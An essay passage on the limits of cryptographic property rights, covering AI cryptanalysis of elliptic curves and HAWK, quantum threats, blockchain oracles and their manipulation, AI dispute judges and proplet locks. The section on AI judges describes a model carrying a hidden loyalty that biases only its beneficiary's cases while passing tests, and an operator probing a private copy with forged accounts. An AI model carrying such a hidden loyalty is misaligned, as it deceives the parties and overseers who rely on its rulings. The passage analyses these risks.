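A forger has to work out Alice's private key *r* from her public key *u*. Bitcoin and Ethereum both use an elliptic curve for this, which is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get another. Alice's wallet starts from a fixed point *G* and adds it to itself *r* times:

*u* = *rG*

The wallet shortens this calculation by repeatedly doubling *G* to get 2*G*, 4*G*, 8*G* and so on, then adding up the ones it needs. That takes a few hundred steps even when *r* has 77 digits. Nobody has published a comparable shortcut for getting back from *u* to *r*.

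There is a weaker shortcut. Suppose Alice's key were a number below one million. An attacker could list the first 1,000 multiples of *G*, then keep subtracting 1,000*G* from *u* until the result appeared on the list. This takes at most about 2,000 steps, instead of up to a million. With *n* possible keys, the best published methods for curves like Bitcoin's take roughly √*n* steps. Bitcoin has about 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, so an attacker would need about 2¹²⁸ steps. In 2025 Bitcoin's miners made around 10²¹ guesses a second. If they could do these steps as quickly, breaking a single key would take them about 11 billion years.

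Nobody has proved that a much faster method doesn't exist. Cryptographers trust the problem because many people have tried and failed to solve it, so that trust depends partly on how many have tried. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) estimates that the field has only a few thousand active researchers. AI could put in far more hours than they have. Cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in cryptography, also suits the way developers train AI models, because an attack either recovers the key or doesn't.

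### A trusted assumption that failed

In October 2026 computer scientists had to give up two assumptions that they had trusted for similar reasons. The first was about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, decades of work had barely improved on it, and researchers assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They assumed the same about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points by the standard method.

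Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) proved both assumptions false in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The running-time exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two authors simplified and extended it. Claude also checked the main results with Lean, a program for verifying proofs.

None of this helps anyone forge a signature, because Bitcoin's security doesn't depend on either problem, and both were already easy by a cryptographer's standards. A computer can solve 3SUM for a million numbers with the textbook method, whereas finding Alice's key would take longer than the Sun will last. The improvement is also tiny. Ignoring other overhead, the new method would be twice as fast only when *n*^0.0008 = 2, which requires a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

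The result is more worrying as evidence about how far to trust a problem because it has resisted attack so far. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, both leading experts, had tried similar approaches without success. They also write that researchers had spent years proving that a faster solution to one problem would give faster solutions to many others, and had taken these links as evidence that all of the problems were hard. Once one problem had a faster solution, the same proofs gave faster solutions to the rest. Cryptography has a similar concentration of risk, since Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the web rely on the difficulty of one elliptic-curve problem. At least one famous assumption, that certain logic puzzles need something close to brute force, survived the October paper.

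### AI cryptanalysis in 2026

By the summer, AI models had begun to find weaknesses in cryptography itself. HAWK, a proposed signature scheme not yet in use, had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. In about 60 hours, and for roughly $100,000, Mythos Preview found an attack that cut the work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The model also sped up the best attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, by 200 to 800 times, but even on that version they are still far too slow to carry out. According to Anthropic, two researchers needed almost a month to convince themselves that the AES result was correct.

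Cryptographers reacted fairly calmly. In Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption*, Espitau credits Claude with "the final piece of a puzzle" researchers had been assembling. In the same article, Roberta Faux of the company Arqit says, "There is nothing you need to change".

In October, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, warned that the signatures on most blockchains might fail within months, according to the Chinese news article *擅长数学的AI能破解密码算法？* (胡, 2026). Yehuda Lindell, who leads the cryptography team at the exchange Coinbase, called it irresponsible to say this without evidence. He knew of no sign that anyone had broken elliptic curves, and he favoured a slower response that combines several kinds of cryptography.

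On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They had told the US government and considered the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses did not affect the new standards for resisting quantum computers. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged a faster move to those standards. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) links that advice to private disclosures by AI companies.

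The companies didn't name the algorithm, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reports that it is elliptic-curve cryptography, and that the finding does not show that Bitcoin has been breached. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, points out that the NSA's interim advice still allows 384-bit curves, which suggests the problem is with 256-bit curves such as Bitcoin's. Wang suspects the NSA has known of the weakness since 2015, when it dropped a 256-bit curve from its approved list. The evidence is circumstantial, because an agency protecting top-secret files might have just wanted a larger security margin.

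In EconoTimes' *StarkWare CEO Warns Potential Algorithm Could Threaten 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Systems* (2026), Eli Ben-Sasson, who runs the blockchain company StarkWare, guesses that an attack might need about *n*^(1/3) steps instead of *n*^(1/2). For Bitcoin this would be 2⁸⁵ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. If miners could compute these steps as fast as they make mining guesses, they would need about 14 hours to break a key instead of 11 billion years. But a step on the curve takes much more work than a mining guess, and mining chips can't do it. If each step took a thousand times as much work, an attacker with machines on the scale of the whole Bitcoin network would need about a year and a half per key. Only a large state or company could attempt that, and only for a very valuable target. For a 384-bit curve the same formula gives 2¹²⁸ steps, the level that engineers regard as safe today, so his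 guess fits the NSA's advice. But it is unconfirmed, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

Telling the government first is sensible if the worry is about criminals, but Alice fears the government, which may then learn how to compute her key before she learns that anyone can. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stopped this research at the US government's request. One objection is that Chinese laboratories will make the same discoveries within about a year and won't announce them. Mowshowitz still thinks the government should make the decision, but agrees that a pause leaves everyone else guessing about what will break and when.

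### Quantum computers and the replacements

Elliptic curves were due for replacement even before the AI results. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered a method that would let a large quantum computer solve the elliptic-curve problem quickly. No existing machine is big enough. In March 2026 researchers from Google and elsewhere, including Drake and the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh, estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the quantum version of bits) could break a 256-bit key in minutes. Google's Willow chip, announced in 2024, had 105. The researchers withheld their design but published a proof that it worked, a form of disclosure Google developed with the US government.

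Alice can reduce her exposure now. A bitcoin address usually contains a fingerprint of the public key, and the key appears on the ledger only when she spends. Neither Shor's method nor any known attack on curves helps much in recovering the key from its fingerprint. Drake therefore advised owners to move most of their money to addresses that have never signed anything. Vitalik Buterin didn't recommend rushing to do this but agreed that such addresses are a good idea when convenient. The protection ends when Alice spends, because her public key is then visible for about ten minutes before a miner includes the payment in a block. That is too short for an attacker who needs a year, but it might be long enough for one with a fast quantum computer.

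A lasting solution requires new signatures, which are among the easiest things in cryptography to rebuild. They need only a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, such as the fingerprint function that ledgers already use. Suppose Alice wants to sign a single "yes" or "no". She picks two secret random numbers, one for each answer, and publishes the fingerprints of both. To sign "yes", she reveals the "yes" number. Anyone can check it against the published fingerprint, but nobody can sign "no" for her without reversing the "no" fingerprint. Real schemes extend this to long messages and many signatures. AI Frontiers therefore argues that cryptocurrencies could survive even if AI destroyed public-key encryption, the technique that lets strangers agree on a secret over an open channel.

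The disadvantage is that the new signatures are much larger. A Bitcoin signature is about 64 bytes. Signatures in NIST's main new standard, ML-DSA, need at least 2,420 bytes, and those in its standard based on fingerprints need at least 7,856. Far fewer payments would fit in a block unless users accepted larger blocks, which they refused to do in 2017. HAWK was attractive partly because its signatures were only 555 bytes, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of conference slides, but it relied on a newer and less tested problem. Anthropic estimates that HAWK's keys would have to double in size to restore the intended security, which removes much of its appeal.

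ML-DSA depends on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and AI has begun to test those as well. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November. One contains a new quantum attack on ML-DSA, which would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattices. So ML-DSA looks like a sound replacement for now, though it has a shorter track record than elliptic curves. As a precaution, a ledger could follow Lindell's suggestion and require two different kinds of signature, so that a forger would have to break both.

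Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. Replacing an algorithm everywhere has historically taken 10 to 20 years. A public ledger is harder to migrate because nobody can do it on an owner's behalf. Once users have agreed on new software, Alice and every other owner must each sign a transaction that moves their coins to a new type of address.

### Freezing exposed coins

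Some owners won't move their coins to new addresses, because they are dead or in prison, have lost their keys or don't follow the news. In July 2025 a group of Bitcoin developers led by Jameson Lopp estimated that more than a quarter of all bitcoin sits at addresses whose public keys are already visible. They proposed that the network stop accepting payments to old-style addresses three years after users adopt the plan. Two years after that, it would reject the old signatures, which would freeze any coins still protected by them.

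Lopp's group argues that somebody will take these coins anyway, probably whoever builds the first suitable machine, and that a sudden sale of millions of bitcoin would hurt the other owners. Opponents reply that Bitcoin's whole appeal is that a valid signature is always enough to move coins. A man jailed for contempt, like H. Beatty Chadwick, could come out years later to find that the network no longer accepted his key. As with any fork, miners, exchanges and users would decide whether to adopt the change, so an owner who missed the deadline would have a claim only if they chose to recognise it.

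If the developers don't freeze the coins, an outsider who computes Alice's private key can produce signatures that no rule can distinguish from hers. The developers have suggested an exception to the freeze for owners who can prove that they know their seed phrase. Wallets use fingerprints to get from the phrase to the key, so an attacker who works out the key from the curve still doesn't know the phrase. This could save the coins of many people with modern wallets, including the man in jail if he remembers his words. It wouldn't work for the oldest coins, whose owners never had a seed phrase.

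The five-year timetable assumed that the danger would come from quantum computers, which nobody has built. If the weakness that Anthropic and OpenAI found can be exploited in practice against Bitcoin's curve, users might have to set a deadline of months instead, and many more owners who still had their keys and had done nothing wrong would miss it.

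## How does a contract learn what happened outside the ledger?

Even if nobody can forge Alice's signature and her contracts contain no mistakes, a contract can act only on what the ledger records. Her loan from Bob needed two deposits, a payment and a date, all of which the ledger records anyway, but most of what people own depends on events outside the ledger.

Suppose Alice and other human shareholders have a right to half the profits of a robot factory. At the start of each year, the company that operates the factory puts $50 million into a smart contract. When the year ends, the contract pays the shareholders half the profit, up to $50 million, and returns the rest of the deposit to the operator. Alice holds 1% of the shares, so a profit of $100 million brings her $500,000. If the profit figure sent to the contract is zero, she gets nothing and the operator gets back all $50 million.

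Somebody has to supply that figure, because the validators can't look it up themselves. They must all repeat the contract's calculation and get the same result, and a website may give different answers at different times, as Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. So a person or machine outside the ledger, called an oracle, writes the profit into a signed transaction. The difficulty of making the oracle trustworthy is known as the oracle problem. Validators can check its signature, but its data bypasses the consensus that protects everything else on the ledger, according to *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022). The early Bitcoin developer Gavin Andresen called using oracles "cheating". *From Reality Keys to Oraclize* (2023) reports that he also said "all of the really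 interesting complex contracts" he could think of needed outside data.

Alice can avoid part of the problem by basing payouts on sales. If the factory's customers paid the contract directly, the contract could keep a fixed share for the shareholders and pass the rest to the operator without anyone reporting anything. But the operator could ask customers to pay somewhere else, and a fixed share of sales could ruin a factory whose costs had risen. Most of those costs arise off the ledger, so anyone who wants a share of profits needs an oracle.

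### Reporters and committees

The simplest oracle is a single trusted reporter, such as an accounting firm. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange for bets on future events, works roughly like this, because its staff decide each outcome from sources named in advance. A reporter can visit the factory and interpret the rules, but it can also lie, and others can bribe or threaten it into lying. Telser's rule for self-enforcing agreements gives a rough estimate of the bribe needed. If the firm earns $1 million a year from honest reporting and discounts the future at 5%, its honest business is worth $20 million. The operator gains $50 million from a false zero, so it can afford a bribe of more than $20 million. The risk of losing their licences or going to prison normally deters accountants too, but only if someone other than the operator directs the courts.

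A committee makes the report more expensive to corrupt. Suppose nine firms report the profit and the contract uses the median, the fifth-highest figure. The operator now has to corrupt five of them, which costs over $100 million if each has $20 million to lose. A committee helps only if the firms look at different evidence. If all nine copy the figure from the operator's own accounts, the operator only has to falsify those accounts.

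In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg exploited a similar weakness to attack Mango Markets, a lending and trading platform on the Solana ledger. He used two accounts to sell himself a large bet on the platform's thinly traded token. Then he bought the token on the exchanges that the oracle watched, which raised its price more than tenfold within an hour. The oracle reported that price correctly. Mango's code treated the winning bet as collateral and let Eisenberg withdraw about $110 million of other people's deposits. He returned about $67 million after a vote by Mango's token holders. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict in May 2025, partly because prosecutors hadn't proved that he told the platform anything false. Kota cites a count of 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, which caused over $400 million in losses.

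### Voting on the answer

Some contracts let a crowd decide. Polymarket, a prediction market that handled over $33 billion of trades in 2025, uses a system called UMA. If the factory contract used it, the shareholders would get their figure like this:

1. Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750.
2. Everyone else has between two hours and two days to object. If nobody does, the answer stands.
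3. An objector puts down an equal bond, and a disputed answer can go to a vote among people who have staked UMA's token, meaning that they have locked it up as a deposit.
4. An answer wins if it gets 65% of the votes, which voters cast in proportion to their stakes.

Voting is rare. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that in over half of UMA's recorded votes, the voters decided only that somebody had proposed an answer too early. But the first stage is safe only if somebody is watching, because if no shareholder objects in time, the operator can get a false zero accepted and take its $750 back.

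Once there is a vote, safety depends on how much the voters could lose. Let *G* be the attacker's gain from a false answer, *S* the total value of the stakes, and *a* the fraction of the stakes needed to decide the vote. Liu and colleagues require that

*a* × *S* ≥ *G*.

Suppose a simple majority decides, and a majority stake is worth $15 million, so all the stakes total about $30 million. The operator gains $50 million from a false zero. It could buy the majority stake, lose all of it and still gain $35 million overall. The stakes would have to total $100 million to make this contract safe. With UMA's 65% threshold, $77 million would be enough, although anyone with slightly more than 35% could then prevent a decision.

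The shareholders could reduce *G* instead. If the contract paid out every quarter, each vote would decide at most $12.5 million, which is less than the $15 million an attacker would lose. This helps only if the same voters aren't deciding other valuable disputes at the same time, because an attacker who corrupts several votes at once loses the stake only once. The attacker may also have bet elsewhere that the factory would do badly, which would make *G* larger than the amount visible in the contract.

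The formula assumes that voters who lie lose their stakes. UMA treats the winning answer as correct and penalizes the voters in the minority, who in a corrupted vote are the honest ones. The attacker loses only the value their tokens lose once people stop trusting the token. If the price fell by 40%, the $15 million attack would cost $6 million. A survey of prediction markets, *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets*, notes that the lower price would make the next attack cheaper. It also reports that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes in 2025, and that 13 wallets together had enough to pass any answer.

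Liu and colleagues examined 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets and excluded 24 from their simulation because the money at risk was more than all of UMA's stakes could secure, even if liars lost everything. They propose adding a trusted authority that reviews votes on appeal. It would not reverse the payout, but it would confiscate the stakes of those who voted for the false answer and use them to compensate the victims. If the stakes were large enough, Alice would get her money. But this authority is in effect a court, and if it answered to the operator, it could confiscate the honest voters' stakes instead.

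The voters also have to find out the truth. Liu and colleagues assume that checking an answer takes about 20 minutes in their most expensive scenario. That seems reasonable for the result of an election or a football match, but checking a factory's accounts would take far longer, and the operator would have to let the voters see them.

In March 2025 UMA's voters wrongly decided that Ukraine had accepted an American minerals deal. Polymarket's users had traded about $7 million on whether it would do so by the end of the month. Somebody proposed "Yes" and somebody else objected, but the voters approved "Yes", with one large holder casting about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket called the episode unprecedented but didn't refund the losing bettors. *SoK* uses this market to illustrate how voters may be afraid to vote for the truth once a large holder has visibly backed a false answer.

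### Signed measurements

The factory's electricity meters, robots and loading-dock cameras could each sign what they record, and the contract could add up the results. Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* describes Sony cameras that already sign each picture so that people can detect later changes.

A signature shows which device sent the data and whether anyone altered it on the way to the ledger, but not whether the device recorded everything that happened. An operator who wanted to hide profits could leave the dock camera running and send half the trucks out through another gate. Anyone who extracted a device's key could invent its readings, and how hard that is depends on how well the device resists tampering. Even perfect sensors would only count things like boxes and kilowatt-hours, while profit also depends on prices, debts and repair costs.

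### Terms that nobody can code

The operator may not need to lie. It could sell the factory's output cheaply to a sister company and buy electricity from another at twice the market price. The factory would truly make no profit, because the money would go to the sister companies. The shareholders could write a rule against each of these tricks, but the operator would look for one they hadn't thought of. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't say what should happen in every situation. Almost all long contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and writing it all down would cost too much.

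Prediction markets show how easily events can arise that a contract's simple wording doesn't settle. One Polymarket market asked whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He then went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that over $200 million had been traded in this market when UMA's voters settled on "No", and that angry traders accused them of unfairness. UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation, and it may have been an honest disagreement about whether the outfit was a suit. Another market, on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, allowed only one winner, but two players shared the title. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) attributes this problem to the contract's framework. In 2026 traders argued over whether to count a company's bitcoin sale that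 took place before a market's deadline but became public only afterwards. The factory's shareholders would face the same question about a profit earned in December and discovered in February.

Somebody can clarify the rules later, but that gives them a lot of power over the result. Nechepurenko found more than 1,500 clarifications by the creators of Polymarket's markets, most issued after the question went to the oracle but before anybody proposed an answer. If the operator could clarify "profit" this way every January, it wouldn't need to bribe voters.

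Lawyers often handle the unforeseeable with deliberately vague terms. The shareholders might require the operator to maintain the robots with "reasonable care", and leave a judge to decide after a breakdown whether the operator did so. *Smart contracts and transaction costs* argues that terms such as "reasonable care", "good faith" and exceptions for disasters can't be translated into the yes-or-no conditions of code.

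### Hold-up, and the case for rigid contracts

*Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) argues that rigidity in a contract can be useful. In a hold-up, one side makes an investment that is worth much less outside the deal, and the other side then threatens to walk away unless it gets better terms. In a famous American case, a cannery company took fishermen from San Francisco to Alaska for $50 each for the season plus two cents per salmon. Once there, the fishermen refused to work for less than $100 plus the two cents. One court upheld the new terms, but a higher court rejected them. It is still unclear whether the fishermen were exploiting the company or had a genuine complaint about their nets.

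People who expect a hold-up invest less. In Holden and Malani's invented example, Corning makes a piece of glass for Apple. Corning can spend $5 to cut its production cost from $16 to $10, and Apple can spend $5 to raise the value of the glass from $32 to $40. If both invest, they gain 40 − 10 − 5 − 5 = $20 between them. But if they renegotiate the price afterwards and split the benefits equally, Corning gets back only $3 of its $5 and Apple gets back only $4. So neither invests, and the total gain falls to 32 − 16 = $16.

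Economists have designed a way around this. Corning gets the right to insist on a default deal, and Apple may make one final offer that Corning can take or leave. Under the default deal, Corning receives $23.33 and has a five-in-six chance of having to supply the glass. Its profit is

with the investment: 23.33 − (5/6 × 10) − 5 = $10

without it: 23.33 − (5/6 × 16) = $10.

Corning therefore loses nothing by investing, and a slightly better default would give it a reason to invest. Apple only has to offer Corning the equivalent of $10 and can keep the rest. It therefore gets the whole $8 benefit of its own $5 investment, so both companies invest.

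The scheme fails if Apple can refuse the default deal or make a second offer. A large penalty would prevent that, but courts often won't enforce penalties that exceed the actual loss, and the parties tend to renegotiate them. Holden and Malani propose a smart contract that automatically takes the penalty and pays it to a third party. In practice, neither the parties nor a judge could stop the payment.

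This works only if the contract can detect the breach. Apple could make its second offer over the phone, and somebody has to confirm that the glass arrived. So the oracle problem remains unless both the offers and the goods are on the ledger.

Holden and Malani also describe a scheme, from the economist Eric Maskin, that needs no outside reporter. In the factory's case, the operator and the shareholders would each report the profit. If the figures match, the contract uses them. If they differ, both sides pay a huge fine to a third party. Each side therefore does best by reporting the figure it expects the other to report, which could be the true profit but could also be zero. If the operator announced in advance that it would report zero, the shareholders would have to agree or pay the fine, which a rich operator could afford more easily than Alice could. More elaborate versions rule out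 the false answer in theory, but Holden and Malani acknowledge that these can fail when the two sides don't know exactly the same facts.

Vatiero (2022), in *Smart contracts vs incomplete contracts*, replies that a contract nobody can reopen also prevents changes that would make the deal work better. If an earthquake closed the factory, a court could fill the gap in the contract or excuse the operator from a payment that would bankrupt it, but code would still collect the payment. Vatiero's earlier draft adds that people rarely know enough in advance to design schemes like the one for Apple and Corning. Holden and Malani partly agree, advising parties to lock in their original terms only when they expect hold-up to do more harm than inflexibility.

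Human shares in a robot factory might have to last for decades, and in that time many situations will arise that the contract's drafters didn't foresee. That supports Vatiero's position. But he compares code with a court that is trying to improve the deal, whereas Alice may have to compare it with a court that answers to the operator. She might reasonably prefer a contract that sometimes produces a senseless result to one that her opponent can rewrite.

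### An AI judge

An AI model might judge whether someone took "reasonable care" without a court. The contract could send the model that term, the accounts and the maintenance records, and act on its answer. Omohundro argues that sophisticated smart contracts need AI to make decisions, and that humans in the process are slow and vulnerable to bribery, blackmail and coercion.

Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and the best one agreed with UMA's final ruling 89.58% of the time. That figure measures agreement, not accuracy, so a model that correctly answered "No" about the Ukrainian mineral deal would have counted as wrong.

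Kota tested three small or older models on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. The best model was right 82.42% of the time, and a confidence-weighted vote among all three was right 83.43% of the time. A majority of three judges who were each right 82% of the time would be right in about 91% of cases if their mistakes were independent, but Kota's models tended to fail on the same questions. Letting them debate reduced their accuracy to about 76%, because models that were confident but wrong persuaded models that were right. When all three agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.87% of the time. Models in late 2026 are far stronger than these, so mistakes will probably matter less than deliberate manipulation.

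AI judgment is also cheap. Kota cites an experimental UMA bot that answers a question for about half a cent. At that price, a model could check every invoice as it arrived instead of auditing the factory once a year, and even a 1% shareholder could afford a separate check. Cheaper checking would help human voters too. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, cutting the average cost of checking an answer from $1 to $0.20 reduced the reward needed to attract enough voters in all but the most demanding 1% of markets from about $120 to $20.

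Forging evidence should also become easier. An operator who wanted to hide $100 million used to need people to invent matching invoices, bank statements and delivery notes, and any of those people might make a mistake or talk. An AI system could produce the whole set with consistent dates and totals, along with video of idle machines. The shareholders could insist on invoices signed by suppliers and customers, since the operator can't forge other companies' signatures. But if the operator also controls the AI systems that run those companies, it can have them sign false invoices.

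Publishing the model would let the shareholders rerun its decision and confirm that nobody had changed the answer, but it would also let the operator test a million false sets of accounts on a private copy and submit one that passed. Keeping the model secret would make this harder, but the shareholders would then have to trust the company that runs it. Omohundro describes cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly, which could show that the company used the promised model without revealing it. They wouldn't show that the model was impartial or that the evidence was true.

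Whoever trains or updates a popular model could decide disputes in every contract that relies on it, with almost no extra effort. If a thousand contracts like the factory's used the same model, a single corrupted update could be worth $50 billion. A hidden loyalty of the kind Forethought describes might affect only cases that involved its beneficiary, so the model could still score very well on tests built from old disputes. Alice's contract could require agreement between models from several developers in different countries, for the same reason that she keeps her keys in different places. It would also have to specify who may replace those models, because one that is hard to fool in 2026 may be easy to fool ten years later, and whoever chooses the replacement could pick one that favours the operator.

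## Can a key control land, machines and computing power?

Even if every oracle is honest and the contract pays Alice her share of the profit on time, somebody still occupies the land under the factory, and somebody can start or stop the robots. Szabo admitted that his title registry couldn't stop thugs from taking physical property. He also described how a registry can become wrong without anyone attacking it, a problem he called "correspondence to ground". For example, squatters may settle on unused land and improve it until everyone who deals with them treats it as theirs, while the title still names an owner who has never been there.

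Szabo suggests several ways to make the record match the real use of the land again. The squatters could start a rival registry and show that it is more accurate than the old one. Titles could expire unless owners regularly signed new transfers to themselves, which would let other people claim abandoned land. Or the registry could record the physical state of each property and make ownership depend on it. Szabo warns that this would make titles less secure and more expensive to check. Somebody would also have to report who is living on each property, which brings back the oracle problem.

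None of these remedies helps Alice if the stronger party has thrown her out of her flat, because they all bring the record closer to who actually has possession, and she no longer does. If each renewal of her title cost a fee, as Szabo suggests it might, she would eventually have a reason to stop paying for a flat she can't enter. The stronger party could also start its own registry and truthfully claim that it showed who had possession more accurately than hers did.

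### What a house token gives its holder

A token that stands for a house has the same problem, and the holder also depends on a company that is supposed to own the house. In the usual arrangement, the company buys a house and divides it into hundreds or thousands of tokens. The ledger records each sale, and the holders receive a share of the rent. RealT, a Florida business, sold tokens for houses in Detroit to investors abroad, who could invest as little as $50. Outlier Media's *Crypto real estate company RealT collected millions from investors for Detroit properties* (2025) identifies 39 houses that RealT sold to investors without a recorded deed. RealT described its token holders as the legal owners, but Outlier Media could not see how it could make that claim without deeds. This can happen without anyone forging a token, because the ledger can accurately record who holds each token even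 if the company doesn't own the house.

Where RealT's companies did hold the deeds, the law treated the companies as owners. Detroit's code makes title holders responsible for fines on neglected buildings, according to a Roosevelt Institute legal memo (2025). The city sued after an investigation of more than five months, according to the City of Detroit's *City scores major win for tenants living in troubled Real Token properties*. In July 2025 a judge ordered all rent to go into an account that could be used only for repairs. Michigan Public's *The model no longer works* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the tokens were worth a fraction of their original value. According to *RealT Review*, on the property website RealOpen, RealT announced its liquidation in July 2026, with roughly $45 per investor left in the account.

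The judge redirected the rent without a signature from any token holder. Detroit's tenants had good reason to welcome this, but a judge who answered to the stronger party could do the same to Alice. Her token would give her a claim on a company that holds the deed to a rented house. Cryptography secures only her control of the token. If no court enforces her claim on the company or the company's claim on the house, she can sell the token to someone more optimistic about being paid, or wait for the company to pay her voluntarily because it wants to sell more tokens.

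A tokenised share in the robot factory is slightly better. If the company keeps some of its money in a smart contract, the shareholders can vote to pay it out, and the directors can't stop them. The shareholders can also vote to replace the directors, but the people running the factory can ignore the result and keep the robots working.

Bitcoin Magazine's *Smart Property in Action*, which supports using blockchains for physical property, concedes that nobody would leave their home because a stranger showed them an entry on a ledger. But it argues that the police could carry out a ledger's verdicts just as well as a judge's, because courts also rely on others for enforcement. The US Supreme Court, for example, has no army and depends on the president to respect its rulings. The comparison is fair, since judgments and ledger entries are both only information until somebody acts on them. But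 replacing the judge with a ledger still leaves enforcement to the police, and Alice's problem is that the police answer to the other side. The article envisions electronics eventually replacing the police too, starting with computers and cars that work only for their registered owners.

### Denying use and obtaining it

A lock can stop a thief from starting a stolen car, but the owner still has to get the car back. This difference between blocking use and recovering the asset hardly matters for bitcoin, because the key is all that anyone needs to move the coins. It matters more when an asset's value depends less on information. The table lists assets in order, from those a key controls best to those it controls worst.

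| Asset | What a taker gets without the key | What Alice can do with only the key |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Nothing | Spend it, if validators cooperate |
| Encrypted file | Unreadable data | Read it, if she has another copy |
| Harvester with an electronic lock | Spare parts, or a working machine if the lock fails | Keep it switched off |
| AI chip that needs a licence | An idle chip, or a working one if the lock fails | Let the licence run out |
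| Flat | Shelter, perhaps without lifts or heating | Lock the electronic systems until somebody replaces them |
| Field | The whole harvest | Show that the title was hers |

Suppose Alice owns the design for a new drug and keeps it in an encrypted file. If the stronger party takes her computer, it gets scrambled data, and she can still use a copy in another country. This protection ends when she shows the design to someone. A manufacturer who has read it can keep making the drug after she withdraws permission, because withdrawing a key doesn't erase what people have learned. The file may also be worthless by itself. If it held an AI model instead, she would need physical chips to run it, and somebody could seize those.

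### Proplets

Szabo (2001), in *Proplets*, tried to extend cryptographic control to physical things. A proplet is a small device built into a machine. It can identify its owner, work out its position and the time, and communicate securely with the owner and other proplets nearby. To start her machine, Alice signs a command with her private key. The proplet looks up the current owner's public key in a title registry and checks the signature against it. If she sells the machine to Bob, the registry lists his key instead, and her commands stop working. If somebody tries to read or alter the proplet's computer, it shuts down, erases itself or self-destructs, depending on how serious the tampering is.

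A thief could pull out the proplet and wire in a different controller. Szabo's defence is "entanglement", which means building the proplet so deeply into the machine that separating them costs too much. He gives the example of a high-performance engine, which can't run unless its controller fires at exactly the right moments. If only the proplet contains the timing, the thief has to work it out from scratch. For very small machines, Szabo imagines mechanical links at the scale of molecules.

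Let *W* be what the working machine is worth to the thief, *R* the cost of removing or bypassing the lock, and *P* the value of the parts. The thief then gets the larger of

*W* − *R* and *P*.

Suppose a harvester is worth $300,000 in working order and $60,000 as parts. If bypassing the lock costs $100,000, the thief still gains $200,000. If it costs $280,000, the thief does better to sell the parts, and an even stronger lock wouldn't reduce the $60,000 they bring. Some phone makers tie the main parts to one device, which makes stolen parts less useful but also makes legitimate repairs harder.

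The cost *R* also falls as the number of machines grows. A team that spends $1 million learning to bypass one model of lock has wasted its money if it has only one harvester, but with 100 harvesters the cost is $10,000 each. AI systems already find flaws in browsers and contracts, so they should make the first bypass cheaper too.

A proplet's owner has to trust the manufacturer's choices, because Szabo expects manufacturers to choose which registry their proplets follow and to write the rules for disputes. Yet he insists that proplets need no trusted third party, a term he calls a pleasant name for a security hole. If the registry split in two, as Ethereum did in 2016, a manufacturer that controlled the software updates could decide which version's owner could start the machine.

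Bitcoin Wiki's *Smart Property* describes a simpler arrangement for cars. The car's computer stores the owner's public key. To buy the car from Alice, Bob prepares one transaction that pays her and moves a tiny, marked amount of bitcoin from her ownership key to his. After she signs it, he gives the car's computer the transaction and enough later block headers to prove that miners have built on it. The computer then replaces her key with his. Neither the payment nor the transfer of control can happen without the other.

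Bob could also lend against the car by becoming its owner on the ledger and giving Alice a temporary access key. If she doesn't repay him in time, her key expires and the car will no longer start for her. Bob must then collect the car himself, or sell it cheaply to somebody willing to collect it. An expiring key requires a clock that Alice can't turn back. The ledger can't serve as that clock, because the car can't check whether she has shown it the latest blocks.

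Car immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without an electronic code, suggest that denying use reduces theft. According to Bitcoin Wiki, about 45% of Australian cars had one, but only 7% of stolen cars did. On those figures, thieves were about 11 times as likely to take a car without an immobiliser. The effect may be smaller or larger, since cars with immobilisers are generally newer and differ in other ways. These thieves also wanted to drive or sell the car, whereas a government may only want to stop Alice from having it.

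### When the lender holds the key

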